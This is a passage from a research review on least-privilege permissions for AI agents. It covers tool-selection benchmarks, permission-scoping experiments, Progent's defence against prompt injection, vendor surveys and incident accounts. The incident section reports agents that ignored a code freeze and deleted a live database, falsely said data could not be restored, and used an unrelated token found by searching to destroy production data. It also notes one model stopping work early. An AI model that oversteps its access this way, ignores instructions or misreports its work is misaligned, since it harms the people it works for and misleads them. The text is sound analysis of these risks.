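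Ordinary safety training did not help much. Yang and colleagues tried an existing method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. It cut one model's score for harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5%, but the model's over-privileged rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Another model's over-privileged rate rose by 10 points. The requests in ToolPrivBench are harmless, so they don't call for the refusals this training teaches.

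Yang and colleagues then trained three small models to prefer weaker tools. The models first learned from worked examples, then practised on new scenarios with a reward for finishing without a stronger tool and a penalty for escalating early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. The models kept at least 95% of their earlier scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool use. But the training scenarios followed the same design as the test, so the improvement may be smaller with real tools.

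### Showing agents how much privilege each tool has

Companies that rent a model usually can't retrain it this way, but they can change what it reads. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reran the 544 scenarios on eight models with a label on each tool, such as "write, cost 3/10" or "administer, cost 8/10". The labels draw on the same literature on priced access as elastic least privilege, but here the agent had no budget and could ignore them. Other runs used an instruction to follow least privilege and retry before escalating, either alone or with the labels. A control run instead labelled each tool with its typical response time.

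The labels reduced early escalation on every model that did it often. On Qwen3.5-397B, for example, it fell from 38.4% to 19.1% of scenarios. The response times did not reduce it on any model, so the effect came from the information about privilege, not the extra text.

Much of this improvement came from agents delaying their use of stronger tools, however. ToolPrivBench doesn't count the use of a stronger tool if the agent has already tried each weaker one once, although every weaker tool works on the second attempt. When Parkinson and colleagues counted every use of a stronger tool, Qwen3.5-397B's rate was 77.2% without labels and 73.0% with them. Kimi K2.5's rate without labels was 18.0% by ToolPrivBench's own measure and 87.3% when every use was counted. ToolPrivBench's measure therefore makes some models look much more restrained than they are, although some of the late escalations may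 be reasonable, because an agent can't be sure that a retry will work after three tools have failed.

The instruction prevented escalation altogether more often, probably because it told the agent to retry. The table shows the share of scenarios that the five larger models finished without using any stronger tool.

| Model | No guidance | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
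| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

Claude's low figures reflect caution. It usually tried each weaker tool once, reported the errors and stopped, so without guidance it finished only 19.9% of scenarios by any route. This is safe, but it leaves the job unfinished, and the obvious way for the user to finish it is to approve the stronger tool.

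Labels take little work to produce. A language model drafted them for all 3,264 tools, and on two small models they still worked when 30% of the costs were random. A company would need to write its own labels or get them from someone it trusts, because a malicious tool supplier could label a dangerous tool as harmless.

### Working out permissions from the task's text

A company can also withhold the stronger tool if it knows in advance that the task doesn't need it. Halil Burak Noyan tested this in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*. His dataset contains 600 invented tasks from six departments of a fictional company, each labelled with which of 15 permissions it needs. He trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. Before the agent starts, the model predicts which permissions the task needs, with a stricter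 threshold for riskier ones. The agent gets a permission only if its department's role also allows it.

Noyan compared this with giving every agent all 15 permissions. The department roles alone removed 27.9% of that access, weighted by risk, and the roles and the model together removed 84.4%. These are shares of all access, including what the agents need, so even perfect scoping would remove less than 100%. His other figures imply that the model removed about 98% of the excess.

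But 23 of the 100 tasks also lost at least one permission they needed. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be between 16% and 32%. Noyan had set a 10% limit for real use before the experiment, and no version of the system met it. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that he gave six examples, wrongly withheld a permission in 11% of tasks but granted an unneeded one in 42%. The small model's rates at the same thresholds were 21% and 23%.

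Errors at this rate could cost more than the excess access does. Suppose the billing agent from the earlier example handles 20 tasks a day, and each wrongly withheld permission takes someone five minutes to fix at $100 an hour. At an error rate of 23%, fixing them would cost about $9,600 over 250 working days, while the expected loss from broad access is $5,000 a year. Narrowing access would save the company money only if the error rate fell below 12%. For the team, which bears a tenth of the loss, the rate would have to fall below 1.2%.

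No agent attempted Noyan's tasks. He assumed that a task succeeds if the agent has every permission on the label, but a real agent might find another way, or fail for a different reason. All the tasks were also legitimate. An attacker who could influence a task's wording could probably get the model to grant too much access.

Some of the errors occur because the permissions are too broad, and a better model can't fix these because it can't grant only part of a permission. A single permission covered reading both public and confidential records in the database, and it accounted for a third of the risk-weighted excess that remained. GitHub's classic tokens have the same problem, since they can't give read-only access to private code.

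Noyan also tested fixed bans on dangerous combinations, such as reading the database and sending web requests. With the model switched off, the bans removed 12% to 14% of the access in three departments but blocked 6% to 31% of their legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions, but the department's role included both, so the ban removed one. A system that blocked an agent only when it tried to use both would avoid most of these failures, but Noyan did not test one.

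Sometimes a request doesn't contain enough information to determine which permissions the agent needs. The benchmark in *Beyond OAuth* (2026) includes tasks that tell an agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The necessary permissions depend on those instructions, so a program that chooses permissions from the request alone has to either grant too many or stop and ask the user.

### Policies written by models

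*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) gave models a task and a view of the computer where an agent would work, and asked them to list which files the agent should be allowed to read, change or run. Across 120 tasks, leading models often left out files the agent needed and also granted access to sensitive or unneeded ones. Making a model stricter or more lenient overall can't fix both mistakes.

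More reasoning time did not solve this. Each model became more consistent in its own kind of error, granting either too much or too little. Splitting the job into two steps worked better. The model first simulated the task and listed everything the agent might need, then checked each item and removed those it couldn't justify. This raised success on tasks involving sensitive files by up to 15.8% for the models that had been too strict, and it made attacks less successful on every model.

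Training may also help when one agent assigns work to others. In a case from *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), an agent had to check a reported boundary change and passed the legal questions to a helper. Before training, it gave the helper the whole documents folder, and after training it gave only the document that defined the boundary. The trained version finished all five attempts and the untrained version finished four. That difference is too small to show that narrower access helps, but the result does show that narrow access doesn't necessarily make a task fail.

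Other systems limit how much the model decides. In *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), the agent submits a plan, and a conventional program calculates the smallest set of permissions that covers it. The user approves any permission the agent doesn't already have. When language models chose the permissions instead, commercial models found the smallest set 70–83% of the time and open models 20–34%. The program also found that six real connectors, which link assistants to services such as Gmail, had more access than they needed.

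MiniScope calculates the smallest set of permissions for the agent's plan, so if the plan includes an unnecessarily strong tool, the permissions cover that tool too, and the user has to notice. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the system asked for confirmation at a rate of 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user. Simulated users don't tire of answering, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts.

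A task may also have no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) describes a task for which either of two Microsoft permissions is enough, neither includes the other, and Microsoft rates them as equally powerful. Someone then has to decide which would do more harm if misused, so a score for finding the "best" permissions depends partly on how the researchers ranked them.

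*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a model write rules about both tools and their arguments, such as allowing Slack messages only to Alice. The model can propose new rules as the agent learns more about the task. A conventional program compares the new rules with the old ones and applies them automatically if they only narrow the agent's access. Any other change needs approval. Only 6% of changes needed approval, although this figure doesn't measure how often a user would be interrupted per task.

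On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, Progent's rules cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on ordinary tasks. Shi and colleagues assumed a careless user who approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, so the result did not depend on the user paying attention. A simpler defence that removed whole tools made agents fail more tasks. But Progent always allowed tools that only read non-sensitive data, which probably helped agents finish their work. The test measured blocked attacks rather than excess access, so an agent could still have had permissions that none of the attacks targeted.

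### The cost of fixed restrictions

Instead of scoping permissions to each task, an organization can impose the same limits on all tasks. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) at the company Accomplish AI measured how much such limits hinder coding agents. They ran 12 agents on 89 programming tasks with and without common corporate restrictions. Under the strictest policy, agents had no administrator rights, could reach only approved websites and could write only to a small part of the file system.

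Every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points. The restrictions made seven tasks impossible, which can explain at most 7.9 points of the drop, so most agents must also have failed tasks that were still possible. Removing administrator rights alone caused much of the drop. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 71.9% to 56.6% at that step, and to 53.9% under the full policy.

The average cost of running the agents rose by between 16% and 167%. The largest increase was for Grok 4.5, from $46 to $123 for all 89 tasks, or less than a dollar more per task. An engineer's time costs far more than that, so the failed tasks matter more than the computing bill. Davidovich and colleagues did not tell the agents about the restrictions, so the agents discovered them only when something failed. Telling them in advance might reduce the cost.

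### Deadlines, approvals and shared accounts

These results matter because a hurried team may let an agent propose its own permissions and accept whatever it suggests. If the model tends to request broad access, broad access becomes the company's policy without anyone having decided on it. Engineers differ in how careful they are, but teams using the same model would tend to make the same mistakes. If the model scoped permissions accurately, however, it would remove most of the six hours of work and the three-day delay in the billing example, and the team would have little reason left to choose broad access.

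None of the experiments put people under that pressure. Most used simulated tools and short tasks, with nobody waiting for the result. ToolPrivBench stops after five turns, while a real agent may work for hours and meet many more errors. The experiments also leave out approval delays, such as a two-day wait for a manager in another department. They give each agent its own permissions, so they don't cover accounts that several programs share.

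How people respond to a wrong refusal may matter as much as how often wrong refusals happen. If someone with a deadline adds the missing permission for that task only, the agent's access stays narrow. If they add it permanently to avoid another interruption, the agent gains a standing permission with each wrong refusal. At Noyan's error rate, an agent that handles 20 tasks a day would face four or five wrong refusals a day.

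## Surveys of companies that deploy agents

Unlike the experiments, the surveys cover people who run agents inside companies and have deadlines to meet. But respondents report what they believe about their employers' agents, which may differ from what the agents can do. Nearly all the surveys' sponsors sell products that limit or monitor access.

Three surveys from 2026 cover agents' access in the most detail. In January, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals. Baron's (2026) report on the survey discloses that Aembit, which sells access management for agents and other software, paid for it and helped write the questionnaire. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence, which sells security for agents and the interfaces they call. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are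 Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports the answers in detail. Illumio, which sells software that limits which systems can connect to each other, published a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, which Zorz (2026) describes in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*.

Okta, a large seller of identity software, published two more surveys, *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) and *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026). Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) compares access with security incidents. *Delinea Report Finds 90% of Organizations Pressure Security Teams to Loosen Identity* (Ordman, 2026) announces a survey for Delinea, which sells products for controlling privileged accounts.

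| Survey | Date | Respondents | Question or statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aembit, in Baron | January 2026 | 228 IT and security professionals | Agents often receive more access than necessary | 74% agreed |
| Cequence, in SecureWorld | Published August 2026 | 202 IT and security leaders | How the company provisions agents | 33% said least privilege |
| Illumio, in Zorz | Published October 2026 | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | We deployed AI tools before the right safeguards | 62% agreed |
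| Okta, workforce | March 2026 | 292 executives and 492 workers | Executives: confidence in visibility into AI tools. Workers: any use of unapproved tools | 90% confident; 52% had used them |
| Okta, security chiefs | June 2026 | 306 security executives | Can identify all agents | 47% confident |
| Teleport | December 2025 | 205 infrastructure security leaders | AI has more access than a human in the same role would get | 70% said yes |
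| Delinea, in Ordman | Published March 2026 | Over 2,000 IT decision-makers | Pressure to loosen identity controls for AI | 90% reported it |

### Shared accounts and borrowed permissions

Respondents to the Aembit survey could give more than one answer about how an agent is identified when it acts. Baron reports that 52% named an application or workload identity, 43% a shared or generic service account, 36% the agent's own identity, and 31% a human user's identity.

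Other questions produce much lower figures for shared accounts. When the same respondents described how an agent's access is typically determined, 11% named a shared or generic account. In Okta's survey of security chiefs, 21% said their organizations governed agents through shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions. In the EMA survey, 3% said that agents share or inherit credentials from people or service accounts.

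The 43% probably includes companies where only some agents use a shared account. A company with one old agent on a shared account and nineteen with their own identities could choose both answers, even though it might describe its typical practice as separate identities. The EMA survey asked about policy, and according to SecureWorld, 54.5% said they required and enforced a unique identity for each agent. Another 32.2% required one but did not enforce it consistently, so some of them presumably also have agents that share credentials. None of these figures measures the percentage of agents that share accounts or credentials.

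Delegated access can come from the person requesting an action or from the person who deployed the agent. In the Aembit survey, 23% said that an agent's access depends on the requester's permissions, which at least avoids the confused deputy problem. In the EMA survey, nearly 11% gave agents the full permissions of whoever deployed them. If an administrator deploys such an agent for a whole department, everyone in it may be able to use the administrator's access.

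More than half of the Aembit respondents said agents at least sometimes inherit access intended for a person or another system, and 19% didn't know. 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than necessary, though most of them agreed only "somewhat". Yet 57% were moderately or very confident that agents had clearly defined identities and appropriately scoped access. The two shares add up to 131%, so at least 31% of respondents must have given both answers.

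These answers may be consistent, because the statement about excess access refers to AI agents in general, and respondents may think that other companies have the problem. The 18% who said their organizations used no agents could only have been giving a general opinion. The 74% is therefore better evidence of what security staff believe about agents than of how many companies give agents too much access.

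### Confidence and practice

EMA's survey came closer to measuring what organizations actually do. SecureWorld reports that 32.7% of respondents gave agents least-privilege access scoped to the task. Another 38.1% gave broad standing access and reviewed it periodically, and 7.9% gave broad access and rarely or never reviewed it. Most of the rest either gave agents the deployer's permissions or had no consistent process. Yet 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed.

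By the same arithmetic, at least 61% of respondents were confident even though they did not provision agents with least privilege. But the 94% combines 48.5% who were "very confident" with 45.5% who were "somewhat confident". If only the very confident are counted, the figure could be as low as 16%. The two questions also differed in scope. According to TechInformed, the provisioning question was about new agents, while the confidence question covered agents in general. A confident company may have granted new agents broad access and narrowed it later, or it may believe that an agent with varied work needs broad access.

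Cequence's headline was that only 33% "actually enforce" least privilege, but this is what respondents reported. Nobody checked their agents' permissions, and some respondents may be mistaken. If the 202 respondents were a random sample, the true share giving this answer could plausibly be between 26% and 39%. Cequence also says the other two thirds run on broad standing permissions, but that group is 46% in SecureWorld's breakdown.

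The response scale affects the size of the gap. In the Aembit survey, 17% were very confident and 19% chose "slightly confident". Some of the people who told EMA they were somewhat confident might have chosen "slightly" if EMA had offered it. EMA also surveyed more senior people, including chief information officers and IT directors, who may know their companies' policies better than the settings on individual agents.

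Okta's two surveys show a similar difference. In March, 90% of executives were confident in their organization's visibility into AI tools. In June, 47% of security chiefs were confident that they could identify all their agents, 46% that they could centrally control what agents reach, and 45% that they could authorize what individual agents do. The June question about identifying agents is stricter, since a person can have a good overview and still miss a few. Zorz reports the same pattern within one group, Illumio's respondents. Of these, 84% claimed visibility into how AI reaches data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

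Delinea's result is harder to explain by the wording of the questions. According to Ordman, 87% said their identity security was ready to support AI-driven automation, while 46% said their identity governance around AI systems was deficient. At least 33% of respondents must have given both answers. Perhaps they thought their governance was good enough to start automating, even though it was deficient.

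### What executives and employees report

Okta also questioned 492 employees in sales, marketing, accounting and other office jobs, all of whom had used AI at work in the previous three months. Just over half had used an AI tool without approval, and 24% did so regularly. Nearly all the executives (95%) were confident that employees used AI responsibly. Executives were also more likely than employees to call their AI policies very clear (65% versus 43%).

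Okta doesn't say whether the executives and employees it surveyed worked at the same companies, so some of the gap may come from differences between companies. Executives can also have good visibility into unapproved tools, for example from network traffic. Still, employees who connect an unapproved tool to their email or files can give it delegated access that the company never reviewed. Sixteen percent of all employees surveyed had given an AI tool login credentials or passwords.

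Okta asked employees for their reasons, which few of the other surveys did. When asked why they used unapproved tools, 80% said using their own account was easier, 78% said their team already used the tool, and 57% said the approval process was too slow or difficult. Only 6% said they didn't know they needed approval. Most of these people knew the rule and went around it, like the employees who shared passwords in the earlier field studies. Their answers explain why people use unapproved tools, but not how much access they give an approved agent.

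### Illumio's ranking of controls

*Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 69% of Illumio's respondents said limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every possible threat. But when they named their two main controls, 25% chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, the smallest share for any option.

Zorz calls this the odd part of the results, but respondents could name only two controls, and some companies may define permissions as their third or fourth. If there had been six options and everyone had picked two at random, each would have received about 33%, so last place with 25% is not close to zero. Outside containment, which ranked near the top, can also limit an agent's access without a list of permitted actions. In the Aembit survey, where respondents could apparently choose any number of safeguards for sensitive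 actions, 59% named policy-based restrictions.

The ranking suggests that most companies don't rely mainly on defined permissions. Guardrails ranked higher. Zorz describes these as instructions and constraints built into the AI itself, and they leave the agent's credentials unchanged. Lagonsin reports that 26% of respondents were even comfortable with AI granting or revoking permissions without supervision.

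The 62% who said they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards were agreeing with a less specific statement. It covers any AI tool, and respondents had to decide for themselves which safeguards were right. A company that added logging a month after launch could agree, even if its agents had narrow access from the first day.

### Teleport's comparison of incident rates

Teleport reports that 76% of organizations with over-privileged AI systems had an incident, about 4.5 times the 17% rate among those with least-privilege access. The report calls access the most predictive factor in the survey, but Teleport's marketing makes causal claims. The headline of a press release from Teleport (2026) says that over-privileged AI systems "drive" the higher rate, and *2026 Research* (Pitts, 2026), a post on the company's blog, says that least privilege can reduce incident rates by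 up to 4.5 times.

Teleport doesn't give the size of the two groups, but its other figures make an estimate possible. Overall, 59% of organizations had a confirmed or suspected incident. If $x$ is the over-privileged share, then

$$0.76x + 0.17(1-x) = 0.59,$$

and $x$ is about 0.71. That is almost exactly the 70% who said their AI systems had more access than a human in the same role would get, so Teleport probably used this answer to sort the organizations.

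If so, "over-privileged" here means having more access than a person would, not necessarily more than the task requires. An agent that watches every server for faults may need wider access than any one engineer. The 70% also combines the 51% who said "slightly" more access with the 19% who said "significantly" more.

The least-privilege group would contain about 60 organizations, about ten of which had an incident. With numbers this small, the true ratio could plausibly be from about 2.5 to 8. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but factors other than access might.

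Differences in how much AI companies use could explain the gap in incident rates. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of heavy users and 15% of light users have an incident, regardless of how much access they grant. If heavy users make up 90% of the over-privileged group and 20% of the other group, the incident rates are 73.5% and 28%. The over-privileged group's rate is 2.6 times as high even though access has no effect.

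Teleport explains its other results in a similar way. Financial companies had the highest incident rate, 84%, which it attributes to their being further along in adopting AI. Companies confident in their AI deployments had a rate of 72%, compared with 33% for the rest, and Pitts suggests that confident companies have deployed more complex systems. FusionAuth, which published its own survey on AI and identity, reports a similar pattern in *Report Connects AI Security Confidence, Likelihood of Breach*. Greater use of AI could explain that pattern too.

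The order of events is also unclear, because Teleport interviewed each person only once. A company that has had an incident will probably investigate and may only then discover how much access its AI has, while a company without one may never have checked. The 59% also includes 24% that suspected incidents but could not attribute them to AI. Poor logs could leave a company unsure both what happened and what its systems can reach.

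Least privilege may well prevent some incidents, since an agent can't delete a database it can't reach. Teleport's survey can't show how many, but a company could find out by narrowing access for a randomly chosen half of its agents and comparing the number of incidents in each half.

Teleport also attributes excess access to static credentials, such as passwords and long-lived keys. As evidence, it gives incident rates of 67% for companies that rely heavily on these credentials and 47% for those that don't, but these rates don't measure how much access the credentials gave.

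### Pressures behind broad access

Several surveys included direct questions about speed. In Delinea's survey, 90% of respondents said that security teams face pressure to loosen identity controls. Two thirds also said that controls are not consistently enforced when they conflict with business speed, according to *Firms relax identity controls to speed risky AI rollouts* (Williams, 2026). AAP reports that in an Economist Enterprise survey supported by the data-security company Rubrik, 90% of business decision-makers were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate or govern them. Among the security chiefs Okta surveyed, 48% prioritized innovation over security.

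These answers are good evidence that people feel hurried, but weaker evidence that hurry led them to grant any particular unneeded permission, because none of the results links the pressure to a decision about access. "Pressure" could also mean anything from an order by the chief executive to a colleague's complaint. IT staff may also find it easier to report pressure from others than their own mistakes.

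The surveys support two assumptions of the economic models, that approval can delay a launch and that narrow access takes work. SecureWorld reports that 67.8% of EMA's respondents had seen a security or governance review delay or stop a deployment. EMA interprets this as a sign that governance comes too late, but it could equally mean that the reviews were finding problems. Half of the Aembit respondents said that setting up and maintaining authentication for a typical agent takes at least a day of engineering time, and another 32% didn't know. Baron plausibly suggests that companies use shared accounts to avoid this work, but she reports no survey question about it.

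Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president at Illumio, the survey's sponsor, told Zorz that "no one wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful", so companies put off restricting an agent until they understand it better, and rarely get round to it. This agrees with what administrators and managers said in the field studies. But Illumio reports no survey question about it, so this is an executive's opinion rather than a finding from the 1,100 respondents.

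Several surveys included questions about who owns agents' identity and access, and the answers are less alarming than the headlines imply. In the results Baron discusses, 28% of respondents named security as the main owner, 21% development or engineering, 19% IT and 9% the identity team, while only 9% said there was no owner. Baron concludes that no single team owns agents' identity and access, but these figures show differences between companies, and each company that named a team could have a clear owner.

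In another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, only 15% of respondents said that more than three quarters of their company's agents have a defined owner. In Okta's survey of security chiefs, 20% left the management of agents to the team that deployed them, case by case. Respondents answered directly about ownership, but the link between missing owners and excess access is again an inference.

In the Aembit survey, 28% of respondents said security or IT is responsible after an agent does something unintended, the most common answer, while 25% said development or engineering and 18% said business or product owners. So in some companies, as the economic models assume, the team that gains from a quick launch isn't responsible for what goes wrong. Among the security chiefs Okta surveyed, 33% named silos between AI and security teams as a barrier to securing AI, fewer than named poor visibility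 (48%) or shortages of money and staff (39%).

The survey questions about tools built around human accounts were direct, but the answers are convenient for the sponsors. Ordman reports that 59% of organizations lack viable alternatives to standing privileged access for software accounts and agents. Teleport found that 69% of respondents agree AI will require significant changes to identity management. A quarter of the security chiefs Okta surveyed treat agents exactly as they treat human identities. Okta also argues that tools designed for people and predictable software leave gaps when companies use them for agents, which is also its case for buying its newer product.

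"Lack viable alternatives" might mean that no suitable tool exists, that the company has not bought one, or that nobody has had time to set it up. Williams reports two more informative figures from the same survey: 68% of respondents said security teams often accept standing access for software accounts and agents, and 73% said standing access increases risk. At least 41% must have said both, so these companies evidently know about the risk and accept it.

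### Sponsors and wording

The sponsors tend to find gaps that their own products fill. Teleport emphasizes static credentials and sells a replacement for them. Illumio emphasizes limits on what AI can reach. EMA's first recommendation is to govern agents' actions as they happen, and *Agents Without Guardrails* (Dasher, 2026), a post by Cequence's head of marketing, ends by recommending a Cequence product that checks each tool call.

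That doesn't make the answers false, and sponsors with less to gain also report weak controls. The consulting firm Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders, and only 21% said their organizations had a mature governance model for agents (Deloitte does sell advice on governance). SANS (2026), a security training organization, gave its sponsors no role in designing or analyzing its survey. That survey found that 92% of organizations don't replace non-human credentials every 90 days. In the Aembit survey, by contrast, 37% said they replace agents' credentials at least weekly. Companies may replace agents' credentials more often than those of older software accounts, but some respondents may also have been guessing.

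Sponsors have more influence over how they summarize the answers than over the answers themselves. Okta reports that 34% of executives said their organizations always apply the same security controls to software workers as to people, and concludes that nearly two thirds apply weaker controls to agents. But that group would include executives who answered "usually" and any whose controls for agents are stricter. Baron's summary says 68% of organizations cannot clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's, but that figure includes everyone who did not answer "very clearly".

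The claim about abandoned projects changed even more. Cequence says that 31% of agent pilots have been paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned. According to TechInformed, EMA had asked respondents what happened to most of their pilots that did not reach production, and 19% said they were paused, while 12% said they were discontinued or abandoned. The 31% is therefore a share of respondents and does not measure how many pilots fail. Cequence also says, without giving a figure, that many of these pilots left live credentials behind. If so, they would be a large source of leftover access.

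### Loose definitions and unseen agents

Respondents may also have had very different systems in mind. Okta's question about agents gave Microsoft Copilot and GitHub Copilot as examples, which many people use mainly to draft text or complete code. Teleport's definition of AI in infrastructure includes compliance automation and chat tools for running systems. A survey for SailPoint, another seller of identity software, described agents as autonomous systems that perceive, decide and act to achieve goals, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents have access to key data across the enterprise*. That description is broad enough to nearly cover a good thermostat. People within one company may not agree either. In the Aembit survey, 63% of respondents said that different teams describe agents inconsistently.

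Reported incident rates vary widely with the wording of the question. In Okta's workforce survey, 58% of executives reported an AI-related security issue or close call. EMA found a rate of 65% when it asked about agents acting outside their intended scope, Illumio found 76% for issues and warning signs, and SailPoint found 80% for unintended actions. OODA Loop reports a figure of 88% from a Gravitee survey, and AAP reports that 98% of Economist Enterprise respondents had experienced a disruptive incident involving an agent. Stricter questions produced much lower figures, with 35% of Teleport's respondents reporting a confirmed incident and 29% of EMA's reporting measurable impact. Many of these events may not have involved excess access.

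Respondents also can't report on agents they don't know about. The Paypers reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 82% of enterprises had unknown agents in their systems. Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps* reports that 23% of respondents to a Rubrik survey claimed full visibility of their agents, a figure Rubrik itself considered too high. EMA's claim that 47% cannot reliably inventory their agents is less certain. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*, this group includes 18% who keep an inventory by hand. A manual inventory could be accurate if there are only a few agents to track.

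The surveys probably understate excess access because they miss agents that companies don't know about. An unregistered agent has not been reviewed, and its owner may have connected it with their own account. The 33% of EMA's respondents who said they provision agents with least privilege were describing the agents that their companies know how to provision.

Even for the agents it knows about, a company has to give a single survey answer that covers all of them. Nearly 40% of EMA's respondents had more than 20 active agents. If a company carefully limits the access of 15 agents but gives five others broad access to its systems, its answer can't show whether those five include the agent that handles payroll.

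## Incidents involving agents and integrations with excess access

An incident report follows one agent or credential, unlike a survey answer, so it can sometimes show where the access came from. People directly involved in four incidents from 2025 and 2026 have published accounts of them, though most of these people had a product or a reputation to defend.

### Replit's shared database

Replit lets people build apps by describing them to an agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it to build an app for his members. After nine days the agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records on executives and over 1,196 on companies, according to SaaStr. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters.

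To build the app, the agent had to change the app's code and try it out on test data. But according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit used a single database for previews, testing and the live app, so an agent that could alter a test table could also wipe the real records. Replit set up its customers' apps this way by default. Lemkin had not chosen it, and by SaaStr's account, it never occurred to the team that the test and live databases would be the same. Sharing one database made changes simpler, according to a summary of Thom's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, a post on the company's blog. With two, someone has to add every new table or column to the live database as well as the test one, and many of Replit's customers are not programmers.

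The agent wrote afterwards that it had "panicked" when the database looked empty. This is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model's explanation of its own conduct is just more generated text. It also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he did. According to heise online, the records were real but the app was a demonstration, and Lemkin estimated that he lost about 100 hours of work.

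Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate databases for development and live use, better recovery tools and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit now states in its documentation that the agent can't modify the live database and can only view a read-only copy of it.

That restriction would have prevented the deletion without removing any access the agent needed to build the app. It would not have enforced the freeze, because the agent could still have changed the code. The agent can also still affect live data indirectly, because Replit copies the agent's structural changes from the test database to the live one when a user publishes an app. Replit flags any changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, which protects users who read the warning.

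The separation also made work slower for some customers. In a Replit forum thread titled *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user called the separation "a little annoying" during active development and asked how to go back. Others suggested connecting the live app to the development database, which would restore the old exposure.

Nobody has documented any organizational pressure in this case. Lemkin was experimenting on his own account, and the broad access came from a default that Replit apparently chose for convenience.

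### PocketOS and the token for web addresses

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, which deleted the live database. The founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

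Nobody had given the agent permission to delete anything at Railway, but it searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Jer Crane had created that token to add and remove custom web addresses, and he writes that Railway's website did not warn him that the token could do anything else. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token had the broadest access Railway offers, covering everything in the user's account. Abdelwahab also concedes that the website didn't make the right choice obvious and that "the path of least resistance" led to a token with too much access.

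Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Crane could have chosen a narrower token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens for one workspace or one project, and says a project token can be limited to one environment. Crane therefore seems to be wrong about environments, but he may be right about operations, since Abdelwahab describes these tokens only by the workspace, project or environment they cover.

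The web addresses presumably belonged to the live system, so a token for managing them would have had to work in the live environment, which also contained the database. Unless Railway restricted what such a token could do there, even the narrowest one on Abdelwahab's list could have deleted the volume. Preventing the deletion would have required a token that could only manage web addresses, or keeping the token somewhere the agent couldn't read it.

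Written rules did not help. Crane reports that his project's settings and Cursor's own instructions both told the agent not to run destructive commands without being asked. Lemkin's agent had also ignored its instructions.

The deletion made the backups unavailable too, and Crane restored a copy that was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars that the rental companies had no record of. Crane spent the day reconstructing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data.

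Railway used to allow 48 hours to undo a volume deletion only if it was made through the website, not through the API. In *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), Railway announced the same 48 hours for both. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well. These delays make an accidental deletion much less harmful, but they don't narrow anyone's access. An attacker with Crane's token could presumably still have copied the data or taken the service offline. Abdelwahab also promised to make the token levels clearer, and Tom's Hardware reports that Railway plans to reassess token permissions.

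Crane blames an industry that connects agents to important systems faster than it makes them safe. He had already contacted lawyers when he gave this opinion. The documented causes are that he did not know what the token could do, the website made it easy to choose broad access, and he left the token where an agent could find it.

### Kiro and the engineer's role

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a disruption to Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that the disruption lasted 13 hours and followed a decision by Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

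Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said that the disruption affected one service in one region, that no customer had contacted the company about it, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action.

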